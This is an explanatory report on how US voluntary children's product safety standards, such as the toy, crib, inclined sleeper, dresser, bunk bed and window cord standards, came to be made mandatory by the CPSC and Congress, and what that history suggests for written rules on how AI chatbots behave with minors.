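# How voluntary child safety standards became mandatory, and what that implies for rules on AI behaviour with minors

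## Voluntary and mandatory standards: the background

A product safety standard specifies in writing how safe a product has to be and how to check it. In the United States, committees drawn largely from industry write most of the standards for toys, cribs and other children's goods, and for decades no law required manufacturers to follow them. Regulators, lawsuits and Congress later made some of these standards mandatory. AI companies and child-safety groups now publish written rules for how chatbots should behave with users under 18, and legislators have begun to turn parts of such rules into law. The history of product standards is a precedent for judging how far that may go.

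### What a standard contains

The US rule on small parts in toys, which is meant to stop young children choking, shows what a safety standard usually contains. According to *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling*, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission's guide for businesses, the rule applies to products for children under three. It excludes balloons, books, crayons, modelling clay, children's clothing and several other categories, including pacifiers and rattles, which have their own regulations.

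No toy, separate part of a toy or piece that breaks off in testing may fit entirely inside a small cylinder about the size of the fully expanded throat of a child under three.

The test method is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1501.4 Size requirements and test procedure*. A tester places the toy in the cylinder without squeezing it, and the toy fails if it fits in any orientation. Otherwise, the tester puts the toy through "use and abuse" tests, which imitate rough play, and then tries each piece that has come off in the cylinder, one at a time. Scraps of paper, fabric, yarn, fuzz, elastic and string do not count. The English dimensions govern, and the metric ones are given for convenience. The procedure is specific enough that two laboratories should get the same result from the same toy.

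Some products that contain small parts, along with balloons, marbles and small balls, must carry a label warning people not to buy them for children under a certain age, and advertisements for these toys must repeat the warning. The maker or importer must also issue a Children's Product Certificate, which certifies that the product meets the rule.

### Voluntary standards, mandatory standards and the ground between

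A voluntary standard is a published safety specification that makers are not legally required to follow. A mandatory standard is one that a product must legally meet before it can be sold. A standard can move from one status to the other without any change to its text.

The main American toy standard, F963, was voluntary before it became mandatory. It is published by ASTM International, a private body, and covers sharp edges, magnets, cords, noise, toy chests and many other hazards. According to CPSC's *Toy Safety*, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 (CPSIA) gave F963 legal force and also ordered binding standards for nursery products. The federal regulation incorporates F963 by reference, which means it names the edition that applies instead of reprinting the text. Any toy made after 20 April 2024 must meet the 2023 edition.

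A voluntary standard can still be hard to ignore. A large retailer can refuse to stock a toy that arrives without a test report, which is close to a legal requirement for a manufacturer that sells through a few chains. A liability insurer can ask for proof of compliance before it covers a firm. Insurers can also put pressure on manufacturers through publicity. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, credits the crash ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety with pushing carmakers towards safer designs.

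Certification marks work in a similar way. Underwriters Laboratories has set standards and tested products for electric shock and fire risks since 1894, and its mark shows a buyer or a shop that a product passed. According to Reed, deaths by electrocution from hairdryers fell from an average of 13 a year to one in seven years after the laboratory tightened its hairdryer standard in the early 1990s. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the standard's effect from that of other changes, but the drop is large.

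Courts are the other source of pressure. An injured family can cite a voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. The manufacturer can cite its compliance in defence, though this seldom settles the case. Such suits may not change product design much. Arnold Elkind, who chaired a federal inquiry into product safety, testified in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970) that the common law "seldom causes manufacturers to take preventive measures".

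Federal law has also given some voluntary standards legal effect. Under *16 C.F.R. § 1031.2 Background*, the regulator must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own when the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. Substantial compliance means that enough of a product's makers follow the standard for the regulator to rely on it. Once the regulator has formally relied on a standard, the standard remains voluntary, but manufacturers, distributors and retailers must notify the regulator of products that don't meet it.

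### ASTM and the CPSC

ASTM International writes standards but has no power to enforce them. Charles B. Dudley, a chemist with the Pennsylvania Railroad, founded it in 1898 as the American Society for Testing and Materials, and it took its present name in 2001. It has more than 30,000 members, over 140 technical committees and about 13,000 standards, which cover metals and petroleum as well as toys. A committee may include manufacturers, retailers, testing laboratories, regulators and consumers. It approves a standard only by consensus, and all interested parties have equal weight, according to ASTM International's *What is ASTM*. However, the CPSC, whose staff take part in many of these committees, describes consumer participants as "difficult to recruit".

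The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal regulator of most household and children's products. Congress created it in 1972 as an independent agency with authority to write mandatory standards, and it also administers older laws on hazardous substances, flammable fabrics, poison packaging and refrigerator doors. In its first four years it issued only three standards under its founding act, for swimming pool slides, architectural glass and matchbooks. The Comptroller General of the United States found in *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster* (1977) that these standards took an average of 834 days each, although the law allowed only 330.

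The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is now less independent than its designers intended. President Trump fired three of its commissioners in May 2025. A federal judge reinstated them, an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2026, and the judge closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). Two new commissioners had restored the agency's quorum on 8 September, according to the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). In that release, the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, speaks of record-setting results. But former staff members fear that the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts, Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports.

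### From refrigerator doors to toys, 1956 to 2008

Before 1972, few household products had a federal safety rule. *Regulation by the numbers* (Kelman, 1974) lists them: fabrics, refrigerator doors, household poisons and toys, each under its own law.

- **1956.** Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act, because children who climbed into old refrigerators to hide could not get out. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition against transportation of refrigerators without safety devices* bars a new household refrigerator from interstate commerce unless its door opens from the inside. The detailed rules took effect on 30 October 1958.
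- **1967.** Congress set up the National Commission on Product Safety, the inquiry that Elkind chaired.
- **1969.** The Child Protection and Toy Safety Act followed the inquiry's interim recommendations.
- **1970.** The inquiry delivered its final report and proposed a single law for all consumer products.
- **1972.** Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act. The CPSC opened in May 1973.
- **1981.** Congress amended the act so that the CPSC had to prefer adequate voluntary standards to mandatory ones.
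- **1990.** Congress added the duty to report products that fail a voluntary standard on which the CPSC relies. Confusingly, the 1990 law has the same title as the one of 2008.
- **2008.** Congress passed the CPSIA. Toys made after 10 February 2009 had to meet F963.

Congress wrote the refrigerator law's requirement itself, without drawing on a private code, and left officials to fill in the details. The law covered only new refrigerators, and old ones remained in basements and dumps for decades. In a later warning, the CPSC reported that 96 children had died in refrigerators since 1973.

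Elkind's testimony in 1970 explains why Congress moved from regulating single products to a general law. His commission associated consumer products with 20 million injuries a year, 110,000 of them permanently disabling, and with 30,000 deaths. ("Associated with" is a looser link than "caused by".) It found about 350 product categories with little or no regulation. Elkind argued that industry's own standards had not filled the gap because makers set them by consensus, which let the least responsible firms hold back the rest. Once agreed, the standards were "legally unenforceable". Congress nevertheless reversed direction in 1981 and told the new agency to rely on voluntary standards. The toy standard did not become binding until 2008.

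### Behavioural standards for AI systems

A behavioural standard states in writing what an AI system should and should not say or do with users. OpenAI's principles for teenagers who use ChatGPT are one example. Such a standard can have the same elements as the small-parts rule, but each is harder to write.

It is harder to determine when a rule for minors applies to a chatbot than to a toy, because a toymaker designs a rattle for babies, while the same chatbot may serve both adults and children. Such a rule therefore depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor. Compliance is also harder to judge. A toy can be checked by seeing whether a piece fits in the test cylinder, but two careful people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the chatbot encouraged a lonely child to depend on it.

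Chatbots are also harder to test than toys. Copies of a toy are nearly identical, so a laboratory can test a few and draw conclusions about the rest. A chatbot composes a new reply each time, and the reply depends on what the user has written, sometimes over weeks. The company can also change the chatbot after release. Nobody could fix every refrigerator already in homes in 1955, but a company can correct a chatbot for all its users overnight. It can also undo a tested safeguard just as quickly.

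California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with human-like, adaptive responses that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Its operator is the person or company that makes it available to users. A safe harbour is a rule that treats a company as compliant if it follows an approved standard or programme. Legislatures can use safe harbours to reward firms for following a standard without requiring them to.

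"Open" can describe either a standard's text or the process of writing it. In this report, an open standard is one whose text anyone may read and reuse free of charge, whether or not outsiders help write it. Any interested party can take part in ASTM's process, but its texts are not free to reuse. The public can view the standards that federal rules incorporate in a read-only online reading room, but may have to buy others. An AI company can do the reverse by publishing rules that anyone may copy but only its own staff write.

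Some advocates apply the product model directly to AI. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to write safety standards for AI products, test products against them and publish the scores. When announcing it, Reed called the work "evaluation, not regulation". The institute concedes that "standards alone do not change behavior", and wants companies to adopt its expectations publicly. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, and claims sole control over its standards and results.

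### How many minors use chatbots

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% of the 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026 had used a chatbot. The share rose with age, from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17.

Other surveys give somewhat different figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, about three in ten of them every day, though its survey took place in the autumn of 2025. At the high end, the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 used them, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The foundation surveyed children in schools, which may explain part of the gap.

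Estimates of emotional use are less settled. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. In the March survey, 37% of children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, but that question was broader and covered only AI users. The JED Foundation also found that students who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health, though its head of research cautioned that the data don't establish which came first.

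Most of the popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but there is little enforcement, and many younger children use them. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports, from a survey of 1,211 young people, that 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used one.

Harm from chatbots is also harder to count than harm from toys was. The early CPSC drew its injury figures from the emergency rooms of 119 hospitals, but emergency rooms do not record children's conversations with chatbots. In the March survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots had seen or read something from one that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult.

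Before product codes became law, investigators counted injuries, committees wrote codes precise enough to test products against, and a public inquiry concluded that voluntary compliance fell short. Congress then legislated, and an agency gained the power to demand certificates. Which of these steps turned the codes into law, and have those steps been taken for AI?

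## How industry committees write children's product standards, and where the process fails

ASTM's Committee F15 on Consumer Products, which ASTM set up in 1973 at the CPSC's request, writes many of the American standards for children's products. F15 has more than 1,000 members and oversees over 100 standards, according to *Consumer Participation*, ASTM International's guide for consumer representatives. Subcommittees do the detailed work. For example, one covers toys and another covers cribs, bassinets and changing tables.

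### How a committee writes a standard

Joining an ASTM International committee is easy. ASTM's *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023) admits people who make, use, regulate or buy the product, and lets committees admit others with relevant expertise. Individuals pay $115 a year and organisations $400, according to ASTM's *Membership & Participation Overview*. Consumer representatives can join free and ask ASTM to cover their travel. Time is a bigger obstacle than fees, because members are volunteers and a project can last for years. A manufacturer can pay an engineer to attend, but most parents would have to attend unpaid.

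Not every committee member gets an official vote. The committee classes each member as a producer (which includes sellers), a user, a consumer or a "general interest" member, such as a testing laboratory. Each company or organisation gets one official vote, and producers may not hold more votes than everyone else combined, so some producers have to wait for one, as ASTM International's *Committee Balance and Voting Requirements* explains. But no share of the votes is reserved for consumers, so a committee can meet the balance rule with very few consumer votes if laboratories, academics and officials hold the other non-producer votes.

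Injury data come mainly from CPSC and poison control centres. According to CPSC, its staff give the committee analyses of deaths and injuries, and may also run laboratory tests and draft wording. Until 2016 the agency's rules barred staff from voting or holding leadership posts. *Final Rule to Amend 16 C.F.R. Part 1031*, drafted by Pollitzer and House, removed both bans. CPSC still works through voluntary standards. In November 2026 it and ASTM announced a stronger one for above-ground pools, with new tests for child-resistant ladders, and cited an average of 376 child drownings a year in pools and spas.

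A task group, ideally of six to eight people, writes the first draft. People can take part without joining ASTM. ASTM's regulations encourage a balance of interests in the task group but do not require one, so a few manufacturers' engineers may choose the hazards and tests that everyone else later votes on.

The subcommittee then votes by electronic ballot. At least 60% of official voters must return their ballots, and two thirds of the votes for and against must be in favour. The main committee votes next, with the same minimum return, but 90% of the votes for and against must be in favour. All ASTM members can vote and comment at that stage, although only the committee's official votes count towards the threshold. A nine-member Committee on Standards reviews whether disputed ballots followed fair procedure, but does not review the technical content, according to ASTM International's *Balloting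 and Handling Negative Votes* (2026).

These thresholds make it much easier to block a standard than to pass one. Suppose a committee has 30 official voters, 15 of them producers, and all of them vote. A draft needs 20 votes under the two-thirds rule and 27 under the 90% rule. Either the producers or the other members can block a draft, but neither group can pass one alone. Under the 90% rule, four votes against are enough to stop it. When a stricter revision fails, the old standard stays in place, which suits companies whose products already meet it.

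A single negative vote forces the committee to respond, though it cannot defeat a draft by itself. The voter must give written reasons, and the subcommittee must consider them even if the voter has no official vote. The item stays on the ballot only if the voter withdraws the objection, sometimes in return for an editorial change, or if the subcommittee finds it unrelated or unpersuasive by two thirds of the official votes cast and records why. Any substantive change at the main committee stage sends the draft back for a new vote at every level. Manufacturers can use these rules to delay strict drafts, just as consumer advocates can use them to delay weak ones.

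A new standard takes 18 months on average, and a revision can take six months or less, according to ASTM International's *What to Expect*. Committees should review each standard every five years, and ASTM withdraws any that goes eight years without a new approval. Large revisions can take years, and ASTM said when it published the 2016 edition of the toy standard that it had taken five.

### Where the toy standard came from

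The toy industry developed the voluntary standard now called F963 in 1976, and the US Department of Commerce published it as PS 72-76, according to ASTM International's *Safer Toys for Children of All Ages*. ASTM adopted it in 1986 and gave it its present number. The introduction to ASTM International's *ASTM F963-23* (2023) names the 1976 document as its origin and lists "producer experience with the original standard" among the reasons for revising it.

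Industry also leads the subcommittee that maintains the standard. The Toy Association's *U.S. Safety Standards* states that the association, which represents toymakers, "leads the multi-stakeholder committee". Joan Lawrence, one of the association's senior vice presidents, chairs it. According to ASTM International, Lawrence says the members include doctors, child development experts, engineers, laboratories and consumer representatives.

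Before F963 became mandatory, federal law covered only a few toy hazards, such as lead paint and small parts, according to Tenenbaum (2016), who chaired the CPSC from 2009. Many companies followed F963 voluntarily, Lawrence told Enright (2018).

### What manufacturers gain

Manufacturers want to know the requirements for a product before they build it, and a shared standard gives them one set of tests to design for. It also gives retailers and parents some reassurance, and it limits how far competitors who follow it can cut costs by using weaker parts. Earls (2016), in an article that ASTM first printed in early 2011, describes how the Juvenile Products Manufacturers Association built a certification service on such standards. The association began certifying high chairs in the late 1970s, and by 2011 its programme covered 22 types of product.

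A voluntary standard can also protect manufacturers from a stricter mandatory one, because the CPSC has had to prefer adequate voluntary standards since 1981. Crib slats are an example. Between January 1985 and September 1996, the agency received reports of 138 incidents in which slats came loose, including 12 deaths of children who became trapped in the gap. It took the first step towards a federal rule in December 1996, according to its proposed crib rule of July 2010, *Safety Standards for Full-Size Baby Cribs and Non-Full-Size Baby Cribs*. Its staff then worked with ASTM, which added a slat test to the voluntary standard in 1999. The federal rule went no further, and the agency formally dropped it in 2010. The 1999 test did not specify how many sides of the crib to test, so a manufacturer could test just one, and slats continued to come loose.

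### Four kinds of failure

The committee process has had real successes, including a standard for infant walkers that preceded a large fall in injuries. When a standard fails, it does so in one of four ways, or in several at once:

- It is too weak, so that products pass its tests and still kill or injure children.
- It comes too late, after years of reported deaths.
- Manufacturers ignore it. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, once had a crib standard that crib manufacturers did not follow, and it is no longer active.
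- It covers the wrong hazard, so that passing its tests says little about the real danger.

Making a standard mandatory directly solves the problem only when manufacturers are ignoring it. If the tests are weak or cover the wrong hazard, requiring them by law changes little and may give parents false confidence.

### Drop-side cribs

A drop-side crib has a front rail that slides down so a parent can reach the baby more easily. The design needs more moving parts and looser joints than a fixed side, and CPSC found that its hardware was the most likely to fail. When a corner of the rail came away, it left a gap in which an infant could suffocate or strangle.

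CPSC counted 32 deaths linked to drop-side cribs from January 2000 onwards. Claims Journal (2010) reported that by July 2010 investigators suspected drop-sides in another 14 deaths, and manufacturers had recalled more than 9 million of the cribs in five years. Earlier deaths include that of Tyler, a baby who died in 1997, according to the safety group Kids In Danger. His parent had bought the crib new, it met federal standards, and the manufacturer had never recalled it.

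ASTM first published its crib standard, F1169, in 1988. The standard included tests for latches, side rails and mattress supports, but these did not adequately check whether the hardware would still hold after years of a child shaking the rails. ASTM revised the standard in 1999, 2003 and 2007 without fixing this problem, and the 2007 changes were purely editorial.

Most of these cribs complied, so better enforcement would not have solved the problem. The CPSC announced 46 recalls of more than 11 million cribs between 2007 and late 2010. All but seven were for defects rather than violations of the federal crib regulations, according to the final version of CPSC's *Safety Standards for Full-Size Baby Cribs and Non-Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2010). Consumer Federation of America (2010) similarly said that most of the recalled cribs could have met the industry standard. Tenenbaum blamed the tragedies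 on "such a weak crib standard".

The standard was also late. F15 members had not finished a durability test for drop-side hardware, and incident reports kept arriving. Donald Mays of Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, proposed that the committee stop recognising the drop-side design. The committee adopted his proposal in December 2009, more than 12 years after Tyler's death.

Drop-sides were only part of the problem. Between November 2007 and April 2010, the CPSC received reports of 147 deaths in full-size cribs and cribs of unknown size. Of these, 107 were unrelated to the crib's structure, including 62 from soft bedding. Structural problems caused 35, of which 18 involved drop-sides and 12 involved other hardware or poor structural integrity. A ban on drop-sides alone would not have fixed those other faults.

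### Inclined infant sleepers

In 2009, Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a padded seat on a rocking frame, for overnight sleep. It held a baby at an angle of about 30 degrees, but paediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep on a firm, flat surface. The federal bassinet rule then being prepared would have required a nearly flat surface, so the Rock 'n Play could not have met it.

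ASTM published a separate standard for inclined sleepers, F3118, in 2015 instead of applying the bassinet limit. It allowed angles of up to 30 degrees, so the committee had in effect fitted the standard to a product already on sale. The standard had requirements for strength, stability and similar concerns, but it did not require evidence that a baby could sleep safely at that angle.

The incline turned out to be the main danger. On a sloped surface, a baby's head can fall forward and restrict the airway. A baby who rolls over may also tire quickly and be unable to move its face away from the padding. Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher who studied the products for the CPSC, concluded in 2019 that none of the inclined sleepers she had tested was safe for infant sleep.

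Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million Rock 'n Play sleepers in April 2019, after reports of more than 30 deaths. By January 2023 the CPSC knew of about 100 deaths in the product, some after the recall. The sleeper may not have caused every death, but the count is very high for a single product.

This is the clearest case of a standard that covered the wrong hazard. In 2017 the CPSC proposed to incorporate F3118 into a binding rule with little change, which would have permitted the 30-degree angle under federal law. The agency reversed its position in 2019 and later set a limit of 10 degrees.

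### Dressers that tip over

A child can tip over a dresser by pulling out its drawers and climbing them. ASTM first published a stability standard for dressers, F2057, in 2000. It required an empty dresser on a hard, level floor to stay upright in two tests. In the first, the tester opened all the drawers. In the second, the tester opened one drawer at a time and hung 50 pounds from its front, roughly the weight of a five-year-old.

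Consumer groups criticised the tip-over test for dressers as too weak because it was much less demanding than conditions in a child's bedroom. Families put dressers on carpet, which can tilt them forward, and fill the drawers with clothes. A child may open several drawers before climbing, and pulls harder on the front than the hanging weight used in the test. *Consumer Reports* called for a heavier test weight in 2018. The CPSC counted about 200 children killed by falling dressers and similar furniture between 2000 and 2022.

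Some manufacturers ignored even this test. In June 2016 IKEA recalled 29 million chests and dressers in the United States after the deaths of six children, and the CPSC said that the furniture did not meet F2057. Making the test mandatory could have removed the IKEA models from shops sooner, but it would have done little about dressers that passed the test and could still fall on a climbing child. A stronger edition of F2057, with tests that account for carpet, loaded drawers and a climbing child, became mandatory in 2023 under a statute that Congress passed in 2022.

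### Do committees know more than regulators?

Industry's main defence of the process is that committees have expertise regulators lack. Earls points out that the CPSC had about 500 employees in 2011 to cover thousands of product categories. Sam Shamie, co-president of the crib manufacturer Delta Enterprise and an ASTM participant for over 40 years, told Enright that the process brings in the people who "retain the historical data and expertise in this field". Mays, one of the more demanding participants, also thought regulators should hear from all sides before writing a rule.

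But expertise didn't prevent the crib failures. Shamie's own company was one of those that together recalled about 2 million drop-side cribs in June 2010.

The crib revision of that year is a good test of the argument, because CPSC staff and industry worked on it together. ASTM had just excluded drop-sides, and Tenenbaum asked for much more. The subcommittee held a workshop on 19 and 20 January, according to CPSC (2010), and worked closely with Patty Edwards, a senior mechanical engineer at the agency. ASTM approved the new standard less than five months later, on 1 June.

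The new shake test applies 27 pounds of force to the crib's rails 9,000 times vertically and 9,000 times horizontally, to simulate a lifetime of shaking by a child. Another test repeatedly drops a 45-pound weight on the mattress support. The standard also restricts wood screws, which tend to loosen, and requires that each crib either be impossible to assemble wrongly or have markings that make mistakes obvious. Testers run the main tests in a fixed order on the same crib, so that damage accumulates as it would in a home.

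Several of the most important parts of ASTM's crib standard came from governments. The shake test and the mattress test came from Health Canada's crib standard, and Canada was already using the durability test that ASTM's standard had lacked. ASTM's 2009 edition tested slats at 56.2 pounds, and the 2010 edition raised this to 80 pounds after tests by CPSC engineers. ASTM credits consumer representatives with the work to eliminate drop-sides. Manufacturers may still have contributed a great deal on hardware and construction.

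Regulators also lacked some relevant knowledge. When the CPSC proposed making the standard mandatory, its staff assumed that the full-size crib rule would have little effect on most child care centres because they used smaller cribs. Child care organisations objected and supplied their own figures, and the agency then estimated a one-time replacement cost of about $387 million. This supports the claim that outsiders know things regulators don't, but the agency learned it from public comments, which it could have sought no matter who wrote the standard.

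Mike Dwyer, who led the manufacturers' association, told Earls that short deadlines could force committees to tighten requirements without the usual testing, and so create new hazards. The concern is reasonable. The CPSC rejected higher crib sides partly because they might stop some falls but lead parents to use more dangerous sleeping places. But the slower process was also dangerous, since babies died while the committee worked on its durability test.

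CPSC staff also worked with ASTM on the 1999 slat revision, which produced a test that a manufacturer could run on one side of a crib. By 2010 the agency had much better incident data, and Congress had ordered it to issue a binding crib standard at least as strict as the voluntary one, so the committee could no longer prevent a stricter rule by failing to agree on one. The final rule strengthened ASTM's text, making two changes to the standard for full-size cribs and four to the standard for other sizes. ASTM had added many of the agency's proposed changes to the latter standard that October, before the rule was final.

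## The legal test a regulator must pass to replace a voluntary standard

Congress ordered the CPSC to make the crib standard binding, and it gave nursery products a faster procedure that skips most of the usual findings. For most other products, the agency must pass a test that dates from August 1981, when Congress rewrote much of the Consumer Product Safety Act. Section 2056 of title 15 of the U.S. Code requires the agency to rely on adequate voluntary standards, and section 2058 lists the other findings it must make before issuing a rule.

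### The test, step by step

In simplified form, an official who wants to replace a voluntary standard has to answer six questions, most of which come from section 2058 of the U.S. Code:

1. Is there a finished voluntary standard for this hazard? The body that wrote it must have given it final approval, though it need not have taken effect. If there is none, go to question 4. (If manufacturers have offered to write one, the agency must explain why it does not expect an adequate standard within a reasonable time.)
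2. Would following the standard eliminate the risk or adequately reduce it? If not, go to question 4.
3. Is substantial compliance likely? If so, the agency must drop its rule and announce that it is relying on the standard, after taking written comments from the public.
4. Do the rule's expected benefits "bear a reasonable relationship to its costs"? The agency must publish an analysis of both, and of the alternatives it rejected.
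5. Is the rule the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk? The agency must also find that the rule is reasonably necessary and in the public interest. To ban a product outright, it must find that no feasible standard would protect the public.
6. When should the rule take effect? The normal range is 30 to 180 days after the agency issues it. A later date needs good cause.

Any consumer, or anyone the rule harms, then has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The court can uphold the rule only if substantial evidence supports the agency's findings.

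To get past the voluntary standard, the agency needs a "no" to either question 2 or question 3, and must then succeed on every remaining question. The act does not define "substantial compliance", and "adequately" is just as open to argument, so much depends on how the agency interprets those words.

### Bunk beds

A small child can slip feet first through a bunk bed gap that is wide enough for the body but too narrow for the head. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bunk Beds* (1999) reported 57 deaths from this and other kinds of entrapment between January 1990 and August 1999. All but two of the children were three or younger. The count was incomplete, and staff estimated the true figure at about ten deaths a year.

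ASTM's voluntary standard for bunk beds, F1427, required guardrails and limited the size of openings. Nobody had measured how many beds met it, but CPSC engineers estimated that about half of those produced from 1979 to 1986 met its upper-bunk entrapment requirements, as did about 75% of those produced from 1986 to 1992. They estimated that up to 90% or more of the beds produced after that met the standard.

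The agency found the standard inadequate. For example, it allowed the guardrail on the wall side to stop up to 15 inches short of each end of the bed, and two children had died after slipping through such gaps in beds that met the standard. But the agency estimated that the ASTM standard would have prevented 39 of the 57 deaths, and the stricter federal rule 42. Preventing three more deaths in almost ten years is a fairly weak basis for calling a standard inadequate, even if the gaps were cheap to close.

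Compliance mattered more. Committee reports from 1981 indicated that the CPSC should generally count complying products instead of complying manufacturers, and should ask whether compliance would reduce the risk in good time. The agency declined to set a percentage that would count as substantial for every product. It decided that 90% was not enough for bunk beds, for several reasons:

- The injury was death, and the victims were mostly infants and toddlers.
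- Children died while using the bed normally. A hairdryer without shock protection, by comparison, has to fall into water before it becomes dangerous.
- Beds last for many years and pass from family to family.
- Almost anyone can build a wooden bunk bed, so new small manufacturers would keep appearing who did not know about the standard or did not think it urgent.

Each year, Americans bought about 500,000 bunk beds, so a 10% failure rate meant 50,000 dangerous ones. Recalls had not solved the problem, even though 48 firms had recalled more than 630,000 beds and kits since 1994. After each round, staff believed that every known manufacturer complied, and then they found others that did not.

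The CPSC had also already tried waiting. The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) petitioned for a mandatory standard in 1986 (CFA, 1999). The CPSC rejected the petition in 1989, when industry was predicting that 90% of new beds would soon comply. Ten years later, compliance was no higher than 90%, and deaths had not fallen.

The CPSC said it might accept lower compliance with a voluntary standard for other products, such as those that rarely kill, that wear out quickly or that come from a few established manufacturers. It also denied that it was acting because a mandatory rule is easier to enforce. Mandatory rules are easier to enforce for every product, so if that were reason enough, the duty to rely on voluntary standards would have no effect.

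The cost-benefit analysis treated beds that failed the ASTM standard separately from those that met it but would fail the new rule:

| | Beds that failed the ASTM standard | Beds that met it but not the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the rule would address each year | about 7 | about 0.5 |
| Benefit per bed | $175 to $350 | $9 to $11 |
| Cost per bed | $15 to $40 | $5 to $10 |

The first benefit figure is about $175 to $350 per bed over a 15-year life, discounted at 3% a year. Between 1.2 and 2.4 million beds in use failed the ASTM standard, so seven deaths a year meant 2.9 to 5.8 deaths per million beds each year. The agency valued each death prevented at $5 million, which makes the benefit roughly $15 to $29 per bed per year.

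The benefit of the rule far exceeded the cost for these beds, but the two were close for beds that already met the voluntary standard. For that second group, the lowest estimate of the benefit was slightly less than the highest estimate of the cost. The commissioners approved the rule by two votes to one, and it applied to beds made or imported on or after 19 June 2000.

### Window blind cords

Young children can strangle on the cords that raise and lower window blinds. The industry's trade body, the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA), adopted a voluntary standard in 1996 that limited cord length, required warnings and eliminated cords ending in loops. It had revised the standard seven times by 2022. The 2018 edition required ready-made (stock) blinds to have no cords, inaccessible cords or very short ones. It set weaker requirements for custom blinds, which made up 44% of units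 sold.

The CPSC knew of 209 deaths and near-strangulations on window cords among children aged eight or under from 2009 to 2021. Its *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) extended the requirements for stock blinds to custom blinds, limiting any accessible operating cord to eight inches. The commissioners approved it unanimously. The agency estimated that the rule would add as little as $24 to the cost of replacing all of a household's custom blinds, which happens about every ten years.

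The agency accepted that custom blinds substantially complied with the voluntary standard, so it argued that the standard itself was inadequate. The standard allowed continuous loops of cord if they came with a tension device, a fitting that holds the loop taut against the wall. But the buyer had to install the device, and some buyers would not. Customers could also easily order a corded blind instead of one with the default wand.

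WCMA sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in September 2023. But in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Judge Pan, 2023), the court sided with the agency on the voluntary standard. WCMA argued that its standard had reduced injuries. The court replied that the agency could aim to eliminate the risk, and that good evidence supported its finding that the standard was inadequate. This reading gives the CPSC broad discretion on question 2.

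The rule failed on the cost analysis, the effective date and the agency's duty to show the public its evidence:

- The CPSC had based its estimate of benefits on the 209 incidents but had not published the reports behind them. WCMA obtained about a third of the reports, heavily redacted, through freedom of information requests. The agency cited the victims' privacy, but the court said it could have removed the sensitive details and released the rest. The reports mattered because the agency could not tell whether the blind was stock or custom in 123 of the incidents.
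- It had estimated costs from the online catalogues of two large retailers, which sold almost entirely stock blinds. Custom blinds cost more on average, and some cost $5,000. The court also noticed a number of arithmetic errors, including a calculation in which 54.4% of 134,867 came to zero.
- It had given manufacturers 180 days to comply. At least 401 commenters called this unworkable, and the agency's own staff recommended one or two years. The CPSC instead relied on one manufacturer's assurance that 180 days was plenty, and did not explain why.

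The agency could have avoided all of these errors, and none of them casts doubt on the danger of the cords. Another appeals court had already struck down the agency's magnet rule in 2016.

Oddly, the stronger voluntary standard, for stock blinds, gained legal force, while the one the CPSC had found inadequate, for custom blinds, stayed voluntary. A companion rule of November 2022 classed hazardous cords on stock blinds as a "substantial product hazard", which exposes sellers to recalls. The CPSC could use that route because it considered the voluntary standard for stock blinds adequate. WCMA's 2022 edition of the standard, which took effect in June 2024, bans free-hanging cords on custom blinds but still allows loops with tension devices, as well as retractable cords that expose up to 36 inches when pulled.

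### Cadmium in children's jewellery

Cadmium is a toxic metal that can damage the kidneys and bones, and children can absorb it by sucking or swallowing jewellery that contains it. In January 2010 the Associated Press reported finding cadmium in children's jewellery imported from China, including one piece that was 91% cadmium by weight. The Sierra Club and other groups petitioned the CPSC for a federal limit later that year.

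ASTM published F2923, a voluntary standard for children's jewellery, in 2011. Under the standard, a part that contains more than 300 parts per million of cadmium must be tested further to measure how much of the metal dissolves out. The CPSC left the standard in place and did not write its own cadmium rule for jewellery.

The 1990 amendments limit when the agency can turn down a petition by pointing to a voluntary standard. According to the U.S. Code, the standard must already exist, so a promise to write one is not enough, and the agency must find that the standard is likely to reduce the risk adequately and attract substantial compliance.

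Under the factors in the bunk bed rule, cadmium was a better candidate for reliance on a voluntary standard, because the harm builds up slowly and there was no record of child deaths to weigh against the standard. But slow harm also makes it harder to tell whether a voluntary standard is working, because parents and doctors are unlikely to trace a child's kidney trouble to a bracelet from years before.

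### Should regulators defer to voluntary standards?

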